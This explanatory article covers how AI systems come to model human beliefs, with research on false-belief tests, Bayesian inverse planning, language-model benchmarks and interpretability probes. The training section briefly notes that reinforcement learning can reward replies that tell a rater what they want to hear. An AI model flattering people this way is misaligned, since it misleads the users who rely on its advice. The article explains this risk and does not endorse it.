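# Training AI to model human minds, and its use in teaching, forecasting and decision support

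## What does it mean for an AI to model a human mind implicitly?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up the concept because a machine that works with people, like a person, can observe what someone says and does but not what they think. A tutor has to guess which misunderstanding led to a wrong answer. Someone forecasting an election has to guess what voters want, and an adviser does better knowing what the client already believes. Each of these guesses is about a mental state, which here means any belief, goal, intention, emotion or piece of knowledge that an observer attributes to a person.

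An AI models a human mind implicitly when it learns to estimate what people believe as a by-product of its training, without labels for what anyone thought. Engineers can instead write a theory of the mind by hand and build it into a machine, but most current systems don't work that way. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous numbers of examples, and nobody gives them a definition of belief. Training can still produce estimates of belief because people act on their beliefs, so a system that has to predict or help people will often do better if it estimates what they believe. It is hard to establish whether a given system does this or relies on something simpler, and the same difficulty arises in the standard test of this ability in children.

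### The Sally–Anne test

In the 1985 version by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, an experimenter uses two dolls, Sally and Anne, to act out a short scene for a child. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne then moves the marble to her own box without Sally seeing. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble.

The right answer is the basket. The child knows that the marble is in the box, so the child has to keep the marble's real location separate from where Sally thinks it is, and base the prediction on what Sally thinks. Leslie (2000) points out that the prediction also depends on a desire, since Sally goes to the basket because she wants the marble and thinks it is there. Psychologists call this a false-belief task, which tests whether the test-taker predicts that another person will act on a belief they know to be false.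 The belief has to be false because, if Sally had stayed and watched, a child could have passed by naming the marble's location without considering her mind at all.

Younger children usually point to the box. From about the age of four, they point to the basket. *Actions do not speak louder than words*, a paper on an interactive version of the task, describes this result as highly robust and replicable. Children understand simple desires before false beliefs, which come late in the sequence that *Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025) describes.

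It is less clear what passing such a test proves, especially for a machine. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) separates two questions that researchers often conflate, whether a model gives the same answers as people and whether it reaches them by the same computation. A lookup table of products gives the right answer to 7 × 8 without multiplying. Similarly, an engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal that touches a mark on its own forehead supposedly recognises its reflection. Current language models pass the classic false-belief stories, but on this argument that alone does not settle how they do it.

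Nobody can test an AI tutor or adviser in every situation it will meet. The computation behind its answers therefore matters in practice, because it affects whether a system that matches human answers in tests will also match them in other situations. If the match held in every situation, it would be good enough for these uses.

### Three senses of "implicit"

An experiment shows why the word needs some care. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network called ToMnet that watched simple artificial agents move around a grid. Each agent had to reach a star and then fetch the object it preferred, but it could see only a window of five squares by five. When it stepped on the star, the other objects had a one-in-ten chance of swapping places. If they swapped outside the window, the agent carried on towards where its object had been, which puts it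 in Sally's position. ToMnet saw the whole grid, including the swaps, and had to predict the agent's behaviour.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 agents and tested it on 40 new ones. It predicted that a swap in view would change an agent's course and that a swap out of view mostly would not, although it didn't distinguish the two cases sharply enough and overestimated the effect of distant swaps. The pattern was much the same when its training included no swaps. But ToMnet could not report where an agent believed the object was until the researchers trained the agents to output their own estimates of where things were, and then trained ToMnet to predict those estimates.

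"Implicit" can describe how a system learned, how it stores information, or how it uses that information. The original ToMnet was implicit in all three senses. It learned from agents' moves, without labels for their mental states. It represented each agent as numbers in the network's internal activity, and no one could read a belief directly from them. It used those numbers to predict moves without putting any of the information into words. When the researchers added belief reports, the training included labels and the output stated beliefs, but the internal numbers were no easier to read.

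Other systems combine these senses differently. MindZero (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is trained without mental-state labels but outputs a written list of a person's possible goals, each with a probability. In *Mind Modeling*, Gena (2026) argues for an explicit user model, a written or otherwise readable record of what a system takes a person to believe, know or want. Gena describes a robot checking in on an elderly person who hesitates and does not mention the day's medication. A conventional user profile might record this as poor adherence. Gena's robot would consider several explanations (the person believes they have taken it, has forgotten, or is avoiding the subject), attach a confidence to each, and ask. Gena does not report a trial of this design, but its advantage is that users can dispute a readable record, whereas they have no comparable way to dispute a pattern of activity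 in a network.

Psychologists mostly call an understanding of other minds "implicit" when people use it without putting it into words. In implicit tasks, researchers ask participants nothing and track their eyes to see whether they look ahead to where an agent with a false belief will go. These results are less reliable than those from tasks with spoken answers. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated* (Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy, 2019) describes a puzzling mixture of successful, partial and failed replications. A large multi-laboratory study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), tested only the simpler contrast between knowing and not knowing. The eye movements of 703 adults clearly reflected this contrast, but those of 521 toddlers did not do so in the predicted way.

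ToMnet's own result is also open to dispute. A replication of its core set-ups in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) again found accurate predictions, but attributed them mainly to patterns in the training data, about a tenth of which were false-belief scenarios. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2018 finding that the behaviour persisted without any swaps in training, so it is unclear how much ToMnet represented about what agents believe.

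### Naming a mental state and acting on it

Applied theory of mind means using an inferred mental state to predict or choose an action. The question "Where will Sally look?" calls for it, whereas "Where does Sally think the marble is?" asks only for the mental state itself. In people, the two abilities usually go together closely enough that the classic test can use either question.

A language model can identify what a person knows and still fail to predict what that person will do. *SimpleToM* (2024) was the first dataset to test both abilities on a large set of short everyday stories in which one character lacks some piece of information. Each story comes with questions about what the character knows, what the character will do, and whether a given action was reasonable. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested Llama-3.1-8B,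 a small model that Meta released in 2024, on these questions. The model identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. From its overall score of 51.5%, a reader could wrongly conclude that it was mediocre at every type of question.

The questions have two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, and 28.9% is well below that. A score this low suggests a systematic error, probably that the model predicts what a character would do if she knew everything the reader knows. If so, the model makes the same mistake that three-year-olds make about Sally, even though it can state the character's belief almost perfectly.

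Reminding the model of the character's mental state before asking about behaviour raised the score to 63.2%, so a good part of the failure came from not using available information. Showing it examples with answers instead raised behaviour prediction to 66.0%, but accuracy in judging whether an action was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. That pattern is hard to explain if the model has a single underlying skill that only needs prompting. These results come from one small, old model, so they don't establish how wide the gap between naming a mental state and applying that knowledge is in the strongest systems. They do show that testing the first cannot replace testing the second. Most practical uses depend on application. A tutor, for example, has to choose the right exercise after identifying a pupil's misconception.

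### Working backwards from actions

How could any system get from observed actions to a mental state? Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from the opposite direction. If we know what someone wants and believes, we can roughly predict what they will do, because people tend to take efficient routes to their goals. Bayesian inverse planning runs this in reverse: it infers goals and beliefs by asking which of them would make the observed actions most likely. In symbols:

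P(mental state | actions) ∝ P(actions | mental state) × P(mental state)

The term on the left is the probability of a mental state once we have seen the actions. The first term on the right, the likelihood, is how probable those actions would be for a person in that state. The second, the prior, is how probable the state was before we saw them. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we multiply the two terms on the right for each candidate state and scale the results to add up to 1.

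Suppose someone walks into a kitchen wanting either tea or juice, with the kettle on the left and the fridge on the right. Beforehand both drinks are equally likely. A person who wants tea steps left with probability 0.9. A person who wants juice steps left with probability 0.3, since people wander, or go for a glass first. We see one step to the left:

- tea: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- juice: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

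The two products add up to 0.60, so the probability of tea is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. If a second step left follows, and each step depends only on the drink, the products become 0.405 and 0.045, and the probability of tea rises to 0.90. Each step left multiplies the odds on tea by three. Tea drinkers step right with probability 0.1 and juice drinkers with probability 0.7, so a step right divides the odds by seven, which more than cancels a step left. Two steps left followed by one right leave tea at only 0.56. The result also depends on the prior. For someone who has juice three mornings out of four, the first step left would raise tea only to 0.50.

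After two steps left, the same numbers give a 0.84 chance (0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.3) that the next step also goes left.

Here the likelihoods are given. Baker and colleagues get theirs from a planner that works out how much effort it takes to reach a goal from each position and makes moves that need less effort more probable, with one parameter for how consistently the agent chooses the best move. They compared the results with the judgements of 16 people who watched dots move through mazes with three marked goals. When a wall had a gap in it and the dot went around the wall anyway, viewers gave a lower probability to the goal that lay straight through the gap. The model did the same, because an agent heading for that goal would have used the gap. These models inferred only goals and assumed that the agent could see the whole maze, so none of them could represent a false belief like Sally's.

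### Why a network learns the answer instead

Adding beliefs multiplies the number of candidates. If the person in the kitchen may also be wrong about where the kettle is, two drinks and two possible beliefs make four candidates. With twenty goals and ten yes-or-no facts about which the person may be mistaken, there are 20 × 2¹⁰, or 20,480. We have to work out a plan for each candidate before we can say how likely the observed steps were, and repeat the work after every new step. Outside toy problems, there are too many candidates to list. Zhang and colleagues call exact inference intractable, meaning no computer could finish it in time to be useful, because the space of hypotheses is infinite and the likelihoods take a lot of computation.

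The alternative is to train a network to output the answer directly. During training, the network processes many example kitchens, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until "left, left" produces something close to 0.90 for tea. When someone walks in later, the network computes a probability in one pass, without listing or comparing candidates. Researchers call this amortised inference, because most of the computation happens once, in training, and is spread over all later uses. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose it for speed, and on their simplest agents ToMnet's predictions came close to the exact Bayesian ones.

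Implicit models are less reliable than explicit ones. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which trains cooperating agents, replaces an explicit Bayesian calculation with a network's learned representations, and acknowledges that the network is unlikely to recover exact beliefs. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) combines the two approaches, using networks for speed and an explicit model of the agents for robustness.

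When training never mentions mental states, a network can predict correctly without representing them. Suppose a network is trained only to predict the next step in the kitchen, and after two steps left it should output a 0.84 probability of another step left. It might get there by representing a probable wish for tea and working out what follows, or it might have learned that people who step left twice step left again 84% of the time. Both methods give the same predictions in these kitchens. The second is a shortcut, a surface rule that gives right answers on a test without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. If the kettle is moved to the right in full view of the person, a network that represents the wish for tea can change its prediction, while one that uses the surface rule will still predict a step left.

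### Three kinds of training

To teach a machine about minds, developers train it on things they can observe. Labelling thousands of situations with what people really thought would be more direct, but Cuzzolin (2026) argues in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that in realistic settings such labels are unavailable and perhaps do not exist.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. At each point in a very large body of writing, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the one that came next. This procedure does not refer to beliefs, but much of the text describes people acting on what they believe, so a story in which Sally saw the marble move continues differently from one in which she did not.

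Supervised fine-tuning is further training on examples of the desired output, such as questions paired with good answers. The answers may state what someone believes or only reflect it, as when a skilled teacher's reply takes account of a pupil's confusion without describing it. Saxena and colleagues compared training on answers with text prediction by giving models a few updates on either the text of some stories or the correct answers to questions about them. On a benchmark of nested beliefs (what one character thinks another thinks), models trained on answers scored higher than those trained on text, by 13.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.7 for OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B. Training on the text alone brought no improvement. On *SimpleToM* the advantage was only about two points. A few updates on a few stories are very little evidence about pretraining on much of the internet, but the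 results suggest that models learn different things from reading a story and from practising answering questions about it.

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score might come from an automatic check, from whether a task succeeded, or from people's ratings. When it depends on how a person behaves or reacts, anticipating that person helps the model score well. In the loop Cuzzolin describes, the system predicts what others will do, acts partly on that prediction, receives a reward or a penalty, and improves its picture of them. The reward need not match the person's interests. A reply that tells a rater what they want to hear can score well whether or not it is good advice.

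All three methods shape what a model has learned about people in general. Cuzzolin's formal definition helps to separate this from knowledge of a particular person. It describes machine theory of mind as a process that takes an agent and returns a model of that agent, which then takes a situation and returns "insights" such as an intention or a likely next action. Rabinowitz and colleagues had made a similar division in ToMnet, where the trained weights were the same for every agent and the network built a new summary of each agent from that agent's past behaviour. In a chatbot, training fixes the weights before the conversation starts. What the chatbot infers about the user has to come from the conversation itself or from a stored record of earlier ones, and those inferences may be quite poor even when the model does well on stories about strangers.

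## Does learning to predict text teach a model what people believe?

Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting the next piece of text, so the model would learn about beliefs at that stage only because doing so improves its predictions. In one story that researchers use as a test, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home, and the final sentence begins "David thinks the wine is in the". A model that keeps track of what David saw will give "garage" a high probability, and the same skill will help it predict many other texts. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may already have emerged spontaneously in language models as their command of language improved.

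On the rival view, a model can predict the word in a simpler way. When a character in a story leaves and someone moves an object, the character usually looks in the wrong place later, because the story would otherwise have little point. People also tend to write "thinks" rather than "knows" when the thought is mistaken. A model that had learned these two regularities would often predict "garage" correctly without representing anything about David. Both sides agree that a model in pretraining has only text to learn from, but they disagree about what it learns from that text and whether false-belief tasks can reveal it.

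According to one theory in psychology, children learn to reason about minds partly through exposure to language. Children who have mastered certain verbs and sentence structures tend to score better on false-belief tasks, though some of the evidence is only correlational. A model trained only on text is a useful test case for this theory, because anything it can do after pretraining can in principle be learned from language alone.

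### Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's alterations

Kosinski gave 40 false-belief tasks to 11 language models. In some, as in the Sally–Anne test, someone moves an object while another character is away. Others use a misleading container. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label but cannot see inside. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, solved 75% of the tasks, a score Hu and colleagues describe as comparable to that of six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models or the classic tasks had never measured it in people.

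Tomer Ullman, one of Hu's co-authors, had responded to an early version of this work in 2023 by changing small details of the stories. In one variant, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn, yet models that had passed the original still predicted that she would believe the label. In others, she cannot read the label, or a friend she trusts has told her what is in the bag. Ullman expected people to find these changes trivial, and he took the failures as evidence that the models had not learned the principle behind the task.

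Neither study could clearly distinguish between the two explanations. The models were closed, so nobody outside the companies that built them could check whether the training data included similar stories. Each result also came from only a handful of systems.

### What pretraining alone teaches

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, dealt with both problems by testing 41 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 12 scenarios like the one about the wine, each in 16 versions. In half the versions the character is away when the object moves, and in the other half the character watches. The last sentence says where the character either "thinks" the object is or "looks for" it. The versions also vary which location comes first and which comes last, so a model gains nothing by repeating the most recent one. The researchers compared the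 probabilities that each model gave to the two locations as the next word, which is very close to what pretraining rewards. They didn't ask the models to reason or explain.

Whether the character had seen the move reliably affected the answers of 14 of the 41 models (34%), always in the right direction. The best models chose the correct location 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The 613 people who read the same stories were correct 82.7% of the time, so adults make mistakes on the task too. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, though the best performer, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), beat some models more than twice as large. In a supplementary test of mostly larger models, every model was sensitive to what the character had seen, but the best score was only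 73.4%.

Trott and colleagues then asked how much of the human pattern the models could explain. If word statistics account for people's answers, then knowing whether the character saw the move should not help predict those answers once a model's probabilities are taken into account. For every model, it still helped. People respond to something in these stories that the models' next-word probabilities don't capture, and they do so after hearing far less language than the models have read. This favours a modest version of the language-exposure theory, in which language teaches part of the skill.

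People were more likely to name the object's old location when the story's last sentence said "thinks" than when it said "looks for", whatever the character had seen. The models showed the same bias, and the size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' effects. So people could have learned this bias from language alone.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found that this bias can make a model look much better than it is. They gave the same 192 stories to 17 models and separated the results for false-belief stories, where the character was away, from those for true-belief stories, where the character watched. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. The researchers also searched the public training data of OLMo 2, a model family used in part of the study, and found none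 of the test stories.

The table gives the share of stories in which OLMo 2 models, right after pretraining, chose the object's old location. I converted these shares from accuracy scores.

| Model size | "thinks", character away | "thinks", character watched | "goes to get", character away | "goes to get", character watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
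| 13 billion | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

A reader who tracks the character perfectly would choose the old location every time the character was away and never when the character watched the move. With "thinks" in the sentence, the 13-billion-parameter model chooses the old location 94% of the time when the character was away, but also 81% of the time when the character watched, so most of its high score on false beliefs comes from the verb. With "goes to get", the same model's answers differ by 44 percentage points depending on what the character saw, and the largest model's differ by 58. Pretraining seems to have taught these models to associate the word "thinks" with false beliefs, but also to have given them some real sensitivity to who saw what, and a score on false beliefs alone doesn't separate the two.

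Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace the stereotype to ordinary usage. People who say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually doubt that Bo went or don't know whether he did. Otherwise they would say "knows". When the researchers injected the internal trace of "thinks" into sentences without the word, OLMo 2's false-belief answers shifted as this explanation predicts. OLMo 2 also became sensitive to beliefs later than it learned grammar. It had learned most English grammar after seeing less than 1% of its training text, but needed about an eighth of the text to do better than guessing on false-belief questions.

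Models tuned after pretraining to follow instructions did better overall and depended less on the wording. Models tuned for reasoning also improved on average, but they did worse on false beliefs when the sentence lacked "thinks". All of these scores come from next-word probabilities, but reasoning models normally write out their reasoning before they answer.

### Do reasoning models withstand altered stories?

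In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested the reasoning models GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, as well as Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. Newer models may have seen Ullman's alterations in training, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles and scored the models on seven of them, with two questions each.

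On five of the seven alterations, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70% without it. In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a box, writes a shoe company's name on it himself, and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model more reliably reach answers already within its ability. This is plausible, but the test had too few questions to establish it.

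Nearly every model failed on the other two alterations. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while he is at school, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. The flower is in plain view when Adu comes back into the room, so the intended answer is that he will look on the suitcase. Every model chose the chest, and in its reasoning, Claude described the story as a classic false-belief task.

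This suggests that Ullman's objection still holds in 2026, but the story also includes a statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, followed by a question about where he "will look". A sensible reader could take that as a question about where he expects to find the flower. Hu and colleagues warn that readers assume a writer mentions something because it matters, so a background sentence can push them towards the wrong answer. They also cite an experiment in which people also did worse on altered stories, though models did even worse. De Haan and colleagues did not give their stories to people, so it would be rash to count these two against the models.

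A larger set of scores, reproduced from earlier work, is harder to explain away. On reworded Sally–Anne stories, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, got 100% of the false beliefs right but only 36% of the true ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, got 38.5% of the false beliefs and 80.5% of the true ones. The reasoning model apparently treated characters as mistaken even when they had seen everything, and an adviser that did the same would keep correcting people who were not mistaken.

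### Knowing what Mary knows and predicting what she does

The stories in *SimpleToM* never say that the main character is unaware of something, so a model has to infer it from the situation. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must then say whether she is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. The dataset has 1,147 such stories, each checked by three people. The table shows how five well-known models did, in order of release.

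| Model | Released | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Reasoning models generally do better, but newer ones do not steadily close the gap, and GPT-5 predicts behaviour less well than o1-preview did a year earlier. In one example of the error, Emily's toolbox has a venomous snake hidden in it, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Even when asked to think step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It assumed that the neighbour would fear the snake, without considering whether the neighbour could know it was there.

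Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helps much more than telling it to think. The reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. It isn't always enough, since GPT-4o still reached only 42.2% on judgement.

The judgement scores may partly reflect a bias towards negative answers. Because the main character is always unaware, the correct answer is always "no" on awareness and "reasonable" on judgement, so a model with this bias would do very well on awareness and very badly on judgement. The behaviour scores are better evidence of a gap, because those questions offer a choice between two actions and the bias cannot explain the results.

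Results on other benchmarks are mixed. *DialToM* (2026) cites a second dataset, RecToM, on which strong models also track mental states but fail to act on them. But Saxena and colleagues found a gap of at most 8.5 points on the OpenToM benchmark. On DynToM, which follows mental states as they change over time, one of their three models was better at applying mental states than at identifying them. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on the stories.

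It is unclear whether the latest models have closed the gap. The newest model in *SimpleToM*'s results is GPT-5, which is now well over a year old, so those results don't show how current models perform. Saxena and colleagues tested models of up to 20 billion parameters in 2026 and call it an open question whether the gap persists in frontier models.

### Choosing the same word without talking

If two people have to meet in a city but cannot contact each other, they may both go to the main station, because each expects the other to think of it. Such an obvious meeting place is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) built a game on this idea to test whether a model can act on what another player knows.

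Two copies of a model each receive a profession, say a tailor and a surgeon, and the same four words: bicycle, scalpel, fabric, stitches. They win if they choose the same word, and they cannot communicate. The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If both know the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both of them.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, and the tailor has to allow for that.
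- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "bicycle", the one word that has nothing to do with either job.

A player who always picks the word closest to its own profession will fail in the first and last cases. Since the words never change, getting all three answers right requires attention to what the players know. A model also has no familiar story to recognise.

Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Two players choosing at random would agree on the intended word one time in sixteen. Google's frontier model Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most other models succeeded just 20–30% of the time, often because that player did not allow for the other's ignorance. When neither knew the other's profession, almost every model failed unless instructed to consider what the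 other player knew, and even Gemini struggled. In some lost games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose the wrong word, the same gap as in *SimpleToM*.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the ten scenarios, so Gemini may have found the intended words partly because it shares the test writer's associations. Each model played only against itself, and nobody has measured how people do. The lack of human results matters most when neither player knows the other's profession. A tailor who saw "scalpel" on the list might guess that the partner was a surgeon and choose "stitches", but the scoring would treat a match on that word as an accident.

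### What can a pass or a failure show?

Hu and colleagues describe how a model's scores can rise without any change in how it works. A multiplication lookup table makes fewer mistakes as correct products are added to it, but it never multiplies. Developers of closed models can raise scores in a similar way, deliberately or not, by training on test questions that earlier versions failed. New questions don't fully solve the problem, because they can also end up in the training data once researchers have sent them to the model.

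A model can also pass for reasons unrelated to the test's history. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there. Failures are just as ambiguous. A model that gets the transparent bag wrong may have trouble reasoning about beliefs, recognizing that people can see through the bag, or keeping track of a longer story.

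One way around this is to check whether a model's answers are consistent across different tasks. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could infer characters' beliefs and desires from their actions in two invented settings with the same underlying structure. Its inferences about beliefs in one setting predicted those in the other fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78, but its inferences about desires did not carry over reliably. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the method would work on any model.

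Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine frontier vision-language models on two psychology tasks. In one, a person on the far side of a set of shelves asks for an object, and the model should ignore objects that the person cannot see. Without written reasoning, the models chose a hidden object in 78% of trials, a mistake more typical of children than of adults. Several did much better with written reasoning. The other task used animated triangles whose movements suggest intentions, such as one coaxing another, and the models attributed less intention to them than most adults do. No model came closest to typical adults on both tasks, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

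A model may reliably pass false-belief tests without using anything specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that models handle these stories partly with a general mechanism for noticing that a representation no longer matches the world. The same mechanism applies to a photograph taken before someone rearranged the room. It is a sensible way to solve the Sally–Anne test and doesn't just rely on the word "thinks", but Sally, unlike a photograph, wants the marble and will go looking for it. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also compute something that applies only to beliefs.

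## What inside a language model represents a person's beliefs?

Test scores rarely show how a model reached its answers, so some researchers examine the numbers it computes along the way. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Dozens of layers then update these lists in turn. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the list at the final token determines which word the model is likely to output next. If a model keeps track of where Sally thinks her marble is, that information must be somewhere in these numbers.

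### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple statistical classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's internal numbers. They might record these numbers as the model processes a thousand stories, half of them about a mistaken character, and train the probe to tell the two halves apart. If the probe also works on new stories, the numbers contain information about whether the character is mistaken.

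However, the model may not use the information a probe detects. A teacher could learn to tell from the handwriting on an exam whether a pupil is left-handed, even though handedness doesn't affect the grade. Similarly, a probe can detect something that never affects the model's answer. It can also detect something that merely tends to accompany a false belief, such as the word "thinks".

Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing the numbers while the model is running and seeing whether the output changes. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give a simple example in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. A model processes the sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue" and, when asked what Anna thinks, answers "blue". The researchers run it again on a sentence with "red", then copy only one small part of its internal state from that run into the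 first run at the moment of answering. The answer changes to "red", so the copied part affects the model's answer about Anna. Another kind of intervention, steering, adds a fixed pattern of numbers (a "direction") to the model's internal state.

Zhu and colleagues combined the two methods in 2024 on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their probes could read both what a character believed and what an all-knowing reader would believe, and interventions suggested that these representations affected the models' answers, even on tasks the probes were not trained on. The survey also reports that models represent the all-knowing view fairly stably, but their representations of other people's beliefs shift with the wording of the prompt, even when it should not matter. This may be one reason why small changes to a story affect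 test scores so much.

Interventions can also mislead, because researchers who search through enough possible changes may find one that produces the expected answer in a way the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing only simple changes, comparing them with random ones, and checking that some of the parts they found also matter in ordinary runs.

A study can also use the two methods to support different parts of its argument. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) steered the small model Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probes for 45 kinds of mental activity then showed stronger signals for perceiving emotion and weaker ones for questioning, and they conclude that emotional understanding produced the improvement. The steering did improve the answers, but the probes show only that the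 emotion signals rose along with the scores. Establishing that emotional understanding was the cause would require changing those signals alone.

### How a model keeps track of who believes what

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces one mechanism that a model uses to track characters' beliefs, from the story it reads to the answer it gives. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other did. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

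The mechanism depends on what the researchers call a lookback. The model puts the same label in two places: next to a piece of information, and later at the point where it needs that information. Attention heads match the two labels and fetch what is stored there. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, this happens in four steps:

1. In layers 20–34, the tokens for the characters and containers carry labels for their order of appearance. Bob is character 1 and the bottle is container 1, while Carla is character 2 and the cup is container 2.
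2. In layers 33–38, the tokens for the drinks carry these labels as well. "Coffee" now has "character 2, container 2" attached to it, along with a label of its own, "drink 2".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so by layer 34 the final token also has the labels "character 2, container 2". Attention heads match them with the labels at "coffee" and fetch "drink 2".
4. The final token holds "drink 2" until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses this label to fetch the word "coffee" itself.

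The indirect method makes sense because the model processes the story before the question. The story alone doesn't show which fact the answer will depend on, so the model labels every fact and retrieves the relevant one later.

The best evidence for the fourth step is a wrong answer the model gave when Prakash and colleagues copied numbers into the original story from a second one, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. When they copied the numbers at the final token after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the model had retrieved the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". That is wrong for both stories, but we would expect it if the copied numbers meant "drink 1", because beer is the first drink in the original story.

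When a story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses another lookback to retrieve what she did. Copying the model's internal numbers from a story in which one character can see the other into its processing of another story changed its answer from "unknown" to the right drink. Because each story had only two characters, the researchers could not establish exactly what this lookback retrieves. They also report results for Qwen2.5-14B and for Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, so the evidence doesn't come only from small models.

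This method is systematic, and a model that uses it does more than associate "thinks" with an object's old location. But numbering things and fetching them by number isn't specific to beliefs, and would work just as well for tracking which tool is in which drawer.

### Is any of this specific to beliefs?

Steele and colleagues looked for where a model separates belief from fact, using sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red". They found that one part of the model stores a colour, and another, at the end of the question, determines whether the model answers with Anna's belief or with reality. Interventions on the first part worked about as well on questions about reality as on questions about belief, so the stored colour has no marker identifying it as a belief. Interventions on the second part switched the answer between Anna's colour and the real one without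 bringing in a colour from the other text used in the intervention.

The same storage also holds beliefs the model has to infer. For example, if Carol saw Anna paint a cup blue but did not see Ben repaint it red, the model has to work out that Carol thinks the cup is still blue. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer in 99% of these cases, but had almost no effect when the text stated the belief outright. Models with 3 billion parameters could not do this task reliably, while those with 7 billion could.

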